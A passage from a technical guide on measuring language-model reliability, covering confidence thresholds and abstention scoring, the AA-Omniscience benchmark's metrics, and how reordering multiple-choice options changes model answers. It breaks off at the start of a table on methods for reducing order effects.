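If the model's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the curve would be flat at a risk of about 40%. Abstaining more often only moves a model along its curve, but the curve itself is lower when the model's confidence better separates correct answers from errors. The model's own abstentions give just one point, so drawing the rest requires a confidence score for every answer, such as the probability the model gives to its chosen letter.

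A tester can use two curves to compare models or methods at equal coverage. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares two ways of deciding which answers to release at t = 0.65, using answers from the open model Qwen3-14B to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The first method asked the model whether its answer was correct and converted the result to a probability. It released 40.2% of the answers, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The second used a version of the model trained to predict which answers were correct. It released about 41%, and 16.2% of those were wrong.

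The second method was less successful on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. Its average score was still higher than the first method's but slightly below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

### How the question format limits the threshold

On a true-false question, a model that picks the more likely answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a threshold below 0.5 never gives it a reason to abstain. With four options, the same is true of any threshold below 0.25.

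| Format | Guessing floor | Penalty at which a blind guess earns nothing on average |
|---|---|---|
| True-false | 50% | 1 |
| Three verdicts | 33% | 1/2 |
| Four options | 25% | 1/3 |
| Ten options | 10% | 1/9 |
| Short answer | Close to 0% | Close to 0 |

Suppose a model knows the answers to 30 of 100 true-false questions and can only guess the other 70. If it answers all 100, it gets about 65 right and 35 wrong. If it abstains on those 70, it gets 30 right and none wrong.

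| Threshold | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | −0.40 | 0.30 |

A tester who used t = 0.25 and saw no abstentions could not conclude that the model was overconfident, because guessing was the right policy. Even the popular net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, has a threshold of 0.5, so it gives no reason to abstain on true-false questions.

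If a model has partial knowledge, the threshold must be even higher to make abstaining the better choice. For example, if the model can rule out two of four options, a guess between the other two is right half the time, so abstaining is better only when the threshold is above 0.5.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy scores help explain why models give false answers instead of abstaining. When a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, an abstention always earns 0. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving it has an expected score above 0. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

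"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench's marking guide may still rate "I don't know" below an answer that contains factual errors.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
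| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Selective accuracy | 43% | 21% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. With a penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini scores higher at any threshold above about 0.08. When both models were instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its correct answers increased by 5.8 percentage points and its errors by 55.9, so only about 9% of the additional answers were correct.

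Testers have long penalized errors, but they usually apply the penalty after the model has replied, so the model can't take it into account. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric" that states the scoring rule in the prompt. At a threshold of t = 0.75, the rule is: "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%. Abstention is scored at 75% correct." A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

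### The four-model experiment

To test the proposal, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's results with and without a simple method for reducing errors. In this method, the model answers each question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. The table shows each model's score without the method and then with it.

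| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

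The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the method lowers for every model. The error rates can be calculated from the first two columns. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while its accuracy fell by 7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method, even though it removed two thirds of GPT-5's errors.

When the prompt stated the rule, the method raised every model's score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage the method's adoption. But the second column shows that a penalty of 1 is enough to favour the method even if the prompt never mentions the penalty. Stating the penalty also improved the models' answers without the method. GPT-5's score on these rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

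The gains in the third column also come from a different method. Because abstaining has no benefit when errors aren't penalized, the model in that column chose the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The result shows that generating a second answer can improve accuracy, but not that the original method stops reducing accuracy.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so always abstaining would have scored higher. With one exception, they abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, although a model could also score below zero by estimating its chances correctly and then failing to apply the threshold.

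The experiment shows which scores would favour the method, but it doesn't test whether developers would change what they build in response. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that does well under an open rubric may still guess too often in ordinary use.

### Does a stated threshold change what a model does?

When a stated rule raises a model's abstention rate, the model may be applying the threshold or only reacting to the mention of abstaining. Moon separated these two explanations by varying the threshold and the wording independently. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) from three stages of training in four model families. Each version answered 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA under Kalai and colleagues' rule. In half the conditions, the prompt also included the line "Reply with only your answer,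 or with 'I abstain'."

| Rule in the prompt | Average abstention without the line | Average abstention with the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| t = 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| t = 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| t = 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Kim and Jung likewise found that instructions mattered more than the size of the penalty.

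Other wording had large effects too. At t = 0.75, one paraphrase of the rule led to 35% abstention and another to 10%. An instruction with no threshold, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, led to 55% abstention.

Abstention was already 93% at t = 0.5, which left little room for a further rise. This explains at most part of the result, because abstention didn't rise without the line either. Moon tested four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

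### The monotonicity check

Moon also looked at each question separately. If a model's estimate of its chance of being right stays fixed and the model follows the rule, raising the threshold can change an answer to an abstention but not the reverse.

| t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Belief that would explain the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Answers | Answers | Above 0.9 |
| Answers | Answers | Abstains | Between 0.75 and 0.9 |
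| Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Below 0.5 |
| Abstains | Answers | Abstains | None |
| Abstains | Abstains | Answers | None |

This monotonicity check is useful because it doesn't require a gold label or knowledge of the model's confidence. Without the extra line, and with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 added, the models failed it on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst version failed on 40.1%. Some of these reversals may be noise, or the stated threshold may have changed the model's belief about its answer.

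A model that always abstains passes the check, so passing doesn't prove that a model follows the rule. With the extra line, no version failed on more than 7.6% of questions, mainly because the models declined to answer almost every question at every threshold.

The models might have ignored the threshold because they had no usable estimate of their chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. For example, a model told that the probability is 80% should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Some seemed to weigh their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability, which may explain part of the low score.

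Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they judged their own answers without help, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. A model that can partly apply the rule to a stated probability may not apply it to its own uncertainty.

Training a model to follow thresholds had mixed results. A version of OLMo 3 trained on examples at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at t = 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, with 64% answered at t = 0.3, 27% at t = 0.5 and 5% at t = 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer more than 90% of questions at t = 0.75.

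### Applying the threshold outside the model

A tester or developer can apply the rule with a separate program instead of relying on the model to follow it. In another of Moon's tests, each model answered every question and then judged whether its answer was correct. A program converted that judgement to a probability and released the answer only if the probability exceeded t.

| Threshold | Answered by the model, with the "I abstain" line | Released by the program |
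|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% |

This method guarantees that coverage falls as the threshold rises, but it doesn't guarantee a better score. At t = 0.5 the program scored clearly higher than the models' own decisions, but at t = 0.75 there was no clear difference. Converting a judgement to a probability also requires questions with known answers. When those came from TriviaQA and the test questions came from PopQA, the program did worse at t = 0.75 than always abstaining. As with the trained selector on NQ-Open, a method that works on one question set may not work on another.

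### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* suggests that abstention is related to confidence, whereas Moon's results might suggest that the two have little to do with each other. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Princeton built the study's four-option questions from SimpleQA. They estimated a model's confidence from the probabilities of the options in the first round, when it had to answer, and used this estimate to predict abstentions in the second, when it could decline.

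GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. At 77% confidence, the model was as likely to answer as to abstain.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a technique called activation steering. They measured the difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference as the model answered new questions. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

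These numbers are slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option. The activity they added may therefore have partly represented a tendency to abstain, not only confidence in the answer.

A model's confidence can also drive its abstentions without making them very useful. When forced to answer, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. With the option to abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and declined 56.6%. If it gave the same answers as before to the questions it didn't decline, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined, compared with 69% of those it answered. The abstentions improved its score only at thresholds above about 0.6, and above 0.69 it would have scored higher by declining every question.

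### Reconciling the two findings

The Google DeepMind study mainly examines which questions a model declines under a given prompt, and finds that the model is less confident about those questions. Moon tests whether the model's confidence cutoff for answering moves when the prompt states a different threshold. A model can decline its least confident answers first even if its cutoff depends on the prompt's wording and hardly at all on the stated threshold.

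Moon's results fit this explanation. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions, but 81% to 84% of those answers were right. When forced to answer every question, they were right about 47% of the time. The models were clearly answering questions they were more likely to get right, even though the threshold had almost no effect on how many they answered.

The Google DeepMind researchers also varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it followed the rule only loosely. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even at a threshold of 46%. Moon points out that it declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a model following the rule would have declined none.

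Model size may explain part of the difference, since the Google DeepMind study used models with at least 27 billion parameters, and the large commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested also responded to the threshold. The prompts also differed. The Google DeepMind prompt told the model to silently rate its confidence and compare the rating with the threshold before replying, while the rule in Moon's prompts didn't spell out those steps.

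The first version of the Google DeepMind prompt barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Their result therefore shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold under a well-chosen prompt, but not that it usually does.

A tester who states a scoring rule should use at least two thresholds and report coverage and selective accuracy at each, because a single abstention rate can't show whether the stated threshold affected the model's behavior.

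### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, is a prominent benchmark that penalises errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions and omits earlier ones that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The other two are:

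Net score = 100 × (correct − wrong)/all questions

Hallucination rate = wrong/(wrong + partly correct + abstained)

The net score subtracts 1 point for an error, so its confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. It ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains scores 0.

The hallucination rate is the proportion of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is easy to misread because the denominator leaves out correct answers, so the share of all answers that are wrong can be much lower. The table compares the two measures for models A and B and for Claude Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) tested on the original version of the benchmark. Some of the Claude figures are calculated from the published ones.

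| | Model A | Model B | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 45% | 67.2% |
| Wrong | 40% | 5% | 23.8% |
| Partly correct | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Abstained | 0% | 50% | 6.6% |
| Net score | 20 | 40 | 43 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 9% | 72.6% |
| Share of all answers that are wrong | 40% | 10% | 25% |

About a quarter of Claude Fable 5.1's answers were wrong, but its hallucination rate was 72.6% because that rate excludes correct answers. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and got the last one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

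The rate can also rise sharply when the number of errors barely changes. The previous model, Claude Fable 5, had a hallucination rate of 63.6%, 9 points lower than Fable 5.1's. But it got about 22% of all questions wrong, only 2 points less than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also got about 2 points more right, so the two models had the same net score.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much if it declines nearly every question it would get wrong. In August 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

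At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed these leaders on version 1.1:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy, best setting of each model | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% | |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

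Gemini 4 Carbon resembles model B, and Claude Fable 5.1 resembles model A. Gemini's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Claude got 68% right and about 22% wrong. Gemini leads at the benchmark's threshold of 0.5, but Claude would lead at any threshold below about 0.35.

Artificial Analysis combines the figures differently in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for 1 minus the hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so it would receive a third of the AA-Omniscience credit even though its net score would be 0.

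## Measuring the effect of answer order

A tester has to ask the same question with its options in more than one order to find out whether the order affects a model's replies. A question with k options has k! possible orders (k × (k − 1) × … × 1). That is 24 for four options and 3,628,800 for ten, so most studies run only a few.

### Choosing which orders to run

The table shows four designs and the cost of running each on MMLU, whose 14,042 questions have four options each.

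| Design | What the tester does | Requests per question | Requests for MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shuffle | Asks in the dataset's order and in one random order | 2 | 28,084 |
| Moving the correct option | Puts the correct option in each position in turn | k | 56,168 |
| Rotation | Moves every option along by one place until each has been in every position | k | 56,168 |
| All orders | Runs every possible order | k! | 337,008 |

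The second and third designs cost the same but treat the wrong options differently, as the radiator question shows.

| Position of "heat" | Moving the correct option | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| First | heat, light, solar, electrical | heat, light, solar, electrical |
| Second | light, heat, solar, electrical | electrical, heat, light, solar |
| Third | light, solar, heat, electrical | solar, electrical, heat, light |
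| Fourth | light, solar, electrical, heat | light, solar, electrical, heat |

When only "heat" moves, "electrical" is last in three of the four orders, so a model that favours the last option is biased towards the same wrong answer in all three. Rotating all four options avoids this and doesn't require a gold label. However, rotation keeps neighbours together. For example, "light" comes straight after "heat" in every order except the one that ends with "heat". The 24 possible orders form six cycles of four rotations each, and this method tests only one cycle.

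The measured flip rate also depends on how many orders are tested. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) tested Laya, a small model that scores the listed options without writing any text. When its answer to a question changed somewhere in the full set of orders, two random orders were enough to reveal the change 77% of the time with three options, 56% with five and 48% with twelve. On 270 twelve-option questions, the flip rate was 26.7% with six orders and 35.2% with 24. Flip rates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of orders, and a single shuffle will usually give the lowest figure.

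Running only the dataset's order avoids the extra requests, but questions whose answer is at A may differ in difficulty from those whose answer is at D, so comparing accuracy on the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of order. Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini score each MMLU option separately, so that it never saw a list. Its accuracy was still lower on questions whose correct option had been at D, at 77.4% compared with 83.5% to 86.6% for the other positions. Much of the difference came from answers such as "all of the above", which a model can't judge without the other options. Of the 41 questions with such an answer, 37 had it at D. Without these questions, accuracy at D was 82.6%.

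### Repeating identical prompts first

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two terms from psychological testing, using "test-retest reliability" for agreement between separate runs of the same prompt and "parallel-forms reliability" for agreement between versions that differ only in irrelevant details. Order sensitivity is a failure of parallel-forms reliability, but a model that lacks test-retest reliability will also appear to lack parallel-forms reliability.

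Random variation between runs can be large. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of how well models interpret satellite images, each model answered the same 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in only one or two of the three runs on 13 questions, while GPT-6 Luna was that inconsistent on 100.

The variation also depends on how the model answers. GPT-6 Luna's answers also varied in Ok and colleagues' repeated runs on MMLU. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) had the same model make decisions in a single pass, without first writing out its reasoning, and it always gave the same answer to a repeated request. The repeated runs therefore have to use the same answering mode and settings as the reordered runs.

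Setting the temperature to zero, so that a model always chooses its most probable output, doesn't remove the need to repeat the prompt. Hanna and Feng used that setting but warn that outputs from models running on a provider's servers can still vary. They repeated some of their methods on 100 questions per benchmark but not the rotation runs, so some of the flips they counted may be random.

The number of identical runs should match the number of answer orders tested. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, whatever the order. Two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Four runs contain at least one disagreement with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴, or about 34%. A tester who compared four rotations with only two identical runs would report a 16-point order effect, even though order doesn't affect this model's answers.

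### Separating position from letter

In an ordinary list the first option is always labelled A, so a model that picks A too often may favour the first position or the letter. Changing the letters while keeping the order of the options separates the two effects.

| Version | First line | Second line | Third line | Fourth line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual letters | A. heat | B. light | C. solar | D. electrical |
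| Reversed letters | D. heat | C. light | B. solar | A. electrical |
| No letters | heat | light | solar | electrical |

If a model is guessing and picks "heat" in both of the first two versions, it is probably following the position. If it switches to "electrical", it is following the letter A. The third version has no letters, so the model replies with the text of an option and position is the only cue. But removing the letters also changes the task, and the scorer has to match text instead of comparing letters.

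Khan and L separated the preference for positions from the preference for letters in another way. They gave Laya lists in which every option had the same description, so the content gave no reason to prefer any option, and they assigned the letters to positions at random. With twelve options, an even split would give each position 8.3% of the probability, but the most favoured position received 18% and the least favoured 4%. To even out the probabilities, 22% of the total would have to move between positions, and 12.5% would have to move between letters. With three options, both figures were about 6%. Khan and L also trained a version whose design hides the order of the options. Its preference for particular positions almost disappeared, but it still preferred some letters.

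These preferences are a poor guide to flips on real questions. Khan and L trained two further versions of Laya on the same examples, one with the options shuffled during training and one without. The shuffled version had the stronger preference among twelve identical options, with a ratio of 2.2 between its most and least favoured positions, against 1.4 for the other. Yet it changed fewer of its answers to real questions (7.2% against 11.4%). A position preference may have little effect when the model can choose between options by their content.

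### Position gap and flip rate

The position gap is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy as the correct option moves through the positions. The flip rate also counts switches between wrong options and changes from an answer to an abstention. The two measures can differ widely on the same replies.

| | Right when it is last | Wrong when it is last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
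| Right when it is first | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Wrong when it is first | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% in both orders, so the position gap is zero. But 12 answers went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, so at least 24 answers changed. The number could be as high as 32, because the model may also have switched from one wrong option to another on all 8 questions it missed twice.

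If accuracy differs by 10 points between two positions, at least 10% of the replies changed. The flip rate over the same orders is therefore at least as large as the position gap, and it can be larger.

Hanna and Feng's results include cases of this. They measured the spread as the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, pooled over all rotations. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU, the spread was only 0.4 points, although 22.5% of its answers changed. When they told Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, the spread fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, but the flip rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%. A tester who looked only at the spread would have concluded that reasoning had nearly eliminated order sensitivity.

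### Requiring the right answer in every rotation

MMBench, a 2023 set of multiple-choice questions about images, introduced a stricter score called CircularEval, which counts a question as correct only if the model is right in every rotation of the answer options. A model that always picks A gets 25% on balanced four-option questions under ordinary scoring and zero under CircularEval. A model that guesses at random each time passes a four-option question with probability (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%.

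When the answer order changes, a model's reply can change, stay right or stay wrong. CircularEval gives credit only when the reply stays right, so Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate limits its CircularEval score on MMLU to about 77%, seven points below its ordinary accuracy. For Laya, we can calculate the full score across the orders that Khan and L ran. Its answers were stable on 706 of 951 questions, and 78.6% of those stable answers were right. Laya was therefore right in every order on about 58% of the questions, although its average accuracy was 69.1%.

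How far the score falls depends on whether the model misses the same questions each time. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in each of four rotations. If it misses the same questions every time, its CircularEval score is also 90%. If its errors are independent, the score is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If it never misses the same question twice, the score is 60%. With ten options and independent errors, the score would be 35%, so scores for questions with different numbers of options aren't comparable.

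Random variation also lowers a CircularEval score. On *EarthRecord*'s questions, GPT-6 Luna was right in 40% of its runs, but it answered only 19% of the questions correctly in all three runs. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 89% and 85%. To find how much of a low CircularEval score comes from the order, a tester can ask each question k times in the same order, calculate the share answered correctly every time, and compare that share with the CircularEval score.

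*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar requirement to questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

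Much of that drop follows from the scoring rule. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each of four prompts right, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right 88.5% of the time. The observed average is close to that, which suggests that the best models' remaining errors are spread across families rather than confined to a few they always fail. Because the test combines repeated tries with changes to the prompts, it measures general reliability and can't isolate the effect of option order.

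### Early explanations

Two papers established that option order affects language models' answers, but they explained the effect differently. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2024), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options could change accuracy substantially. They conjectured that this happens when a model is uncertain among its top two or three options, so their placement influences which one it picks.

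In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024), Zheng and colleagues attribute more of the bias to the letters. They argue that a model assigns some letters a higher prior probability than others, whatever answers they label. Their remedy, PriDe, estimates this preference from a small sample of questions and removes it from the model's probabilities on the rest. Hanna and Feng report that Zheng and colleagues also found that removing the letters reduced the bias but usually lowered accuracy.

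The explanations are compatible, since a small preference for a letter matters most when two options are nearly tied. But they suggest different measurements. A fixed preference for one letter or position should appear as a position gap, while an effect that favours different positions on different questions may appear only as flips.

### Position gaps on MMLU

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured the position gap for eight models of very different sizes. They put the correct option at A for all the MMLU questions, then at B, then C, then D. They either asked for a direct answer or told the model to think step by step, each with and without five worked examples in the prompt. None of the models used a built-in reasoning mode for these tests. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

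| Model | Direct | Step by step | Direct, with examples | Step by step, with examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
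| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 4.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much smaller gaps. The smallest model clearly has a much larger gap than the rest, but the trend among the others is weak. Qwen3-32B has the lowest average gap, below that of the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4, and Qwen3-235B's gap for direct answers is almost twice that of Qwen3-8B.

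The prompt made a more consistent difference. Without examples, telling the models to think step by step reduced the gap for six of the eight, left GPT-5.2's unchanged, and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's from 1.6 to 3.4 points. The worked examples sometimes widened the gap, most of all for Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct option moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suggest that examples can introduce their own bias, for instance if the examples' correct answers are spread unevenly over the letters.

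GPT-5.2 is an exception to the benefit of step-by-step prompts. Its largest gap in English, 8.1 points, came with step-by-step examples, while every other model had a gap of 5.5 points or less with that prompt. Its gap was even larger in Chinese. For each of the other languages, Li and colleagues used 1,425 translated questions and the step-by-step prompt without examples.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
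|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

A gap is a maximum minus a minimum, so it can't be negative, and chance alone will usually make it positive. With 1,425 questions, random changes in the replies could easily produce a gap of about one point. DeepSeek-V4's 1.6-point gap in Spanish is therefore weak evidence that answer order matters, but chance can't explain GPT-5.2's 20.8-point gap in Chinese. A model with a small gap in English may still have a large one in another language.

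Li and colleagues also tested the two DeepSeek models in their built-in reasoning mode. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy became more even across answer positions, while DeepSeek-V4's gap was already small, which left little room for improvement. Li and colleagues describe models with this mode as nearly immune to position bias, but their evidence on multiple-choice questions covers only two models from one company and measures only the accuracy gap. Flips need a separate check because they can persist when models are prompted to reason. In Hanna and Feng's test, a reasoning prompt lowered GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU only from 20.3% to about 13%, and barely changed Llama's.

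### Flips, the number of options and uncertainty

Huang and colleagues shuffled the options once per question to measure flips, using models that return a probability for each option in a single pass. They varied the number of options by removing wrong ones from two classification tasks with 20 possible answers each. One task classifies bank customers' requests, and the other classifies newsgroup posts by topic. The results are averages for two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B.

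| Options | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.8% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 89.8% | 5.7% |
| 8 | 84.4% | 8.5% |
| 12 | 79.3% | 10.6% |
| 16 | 77.0% | 14.0% |
| 20 | 73.0% | 14.4% |

They attribute the rise to uncertainty. To measure uncertainty without the influence of order, they asked the model about each option alone, as a yes-or-no question, and converted the answers to probabilities that add up to 100%. With 20 options, Qwen3-8B changed more than a third of its answers when its top option had a probability below 80%, and 7% when that probability was at least 99.9%. As the list grew from 2 to 20 options, the share of questions where the top option had a probability of at least 99.9% fell from 82% to 43%.

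The model's confidence when it saw the whole list was much less informative. It averaged 93% on the most uncertain questions and 99.5% on the most certain, so it would have given users little warning that an answer depended on the order. For Laya, by contrast, ordinary confidence was a useful guide. Khan and L averaged it over the orders and found a flip rate of 54% in the least confident third of questions and 8% in the most confident third.

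These results support Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture. In over 90% of flips, at least one of the two answers was among the three options the model had rated highest when it judged them alone. But the placement of those three options doesn't fully explain the flips. In a second test, Huang and colleagues kept the top three options in place, with the same letters, and shuffled only the other 17. Qwen3-8B changed 15.3% of its answers, about as many as when only the top three moved (14.0%). A preference for certain positions or letters among the top three can't explain these changes, because those options hadn't moved.

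The number of options matters less than difficulty when the questions come from different datasets.

| Dataset | Options | GPT-6 Luna: accuracy | GPT-6 Luna: flip rate | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank requests | 20 | 85.5% | 5.9% | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| Newsgroups | 20 | 75.2% | 6.7% | 68.0% | 18.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 61.8% | 27.7% | 47.6% | 44.4% |
| Typed Decisions | 4–5 | 65.5% | 18.7% | 62.7% | 12.2% |
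| JevBench | 3–6 | 89.2% | 7.2% | 66.2% | 21.6% |

GPT-6 Luna changed 27.7% of its answers on MMLU-Pro when the answer order changed, but only about 6% on the tasks with twice as many options. MMLU-Pro was also the dataset on which both models were least accurate. Since GPT-6 Luna gave the same answer whenever Huang and colleagues repeated a request, random variation doesn't explain these changes.

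### Reconciling the gaps with the flips

GPT-5.2's gaps of 2 to 8 points in English look far less serious than GPT-6 Luna's flip rate of 27.7%, but the difference need not come from the models. Qwen3-8B, which both studies tested, had a position gap of 6.6 points on MMLU when it answered directly and a flip rate of 44.4% on MMLU-Pro.

Part of the contrast comes from the measures. Gains and losses cancel out in a gap, but a flip rate counts both, so a 27.7% flip rate is compatible with a gap of zero. The MMLU-Pro questions are also harder and have more options, so two options are more often nearly tied for a model.

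The answering mode probably also contributes. A model that reasons in writing can work out an answer before it commits to an option, whereas the models in Huang and colleagues' study had to choose in one pass. Answering mode can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5.2 had a gap of only 3.6 points when it answered MMLU questions directly. At least 3.6% of its answers must have changed, but the true flip rate could be several times higher. A direct comparison would need both measures to come from the same questions, with the same answer orders and answering mode.

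### Measuring the effect and removing it

Several methods make answers depend less on the order, but each changes the system under test. The table shows how two of them affected GPT-6 Luna's MMLU-Pro answers in Huang and colleagues' study.

| Method | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
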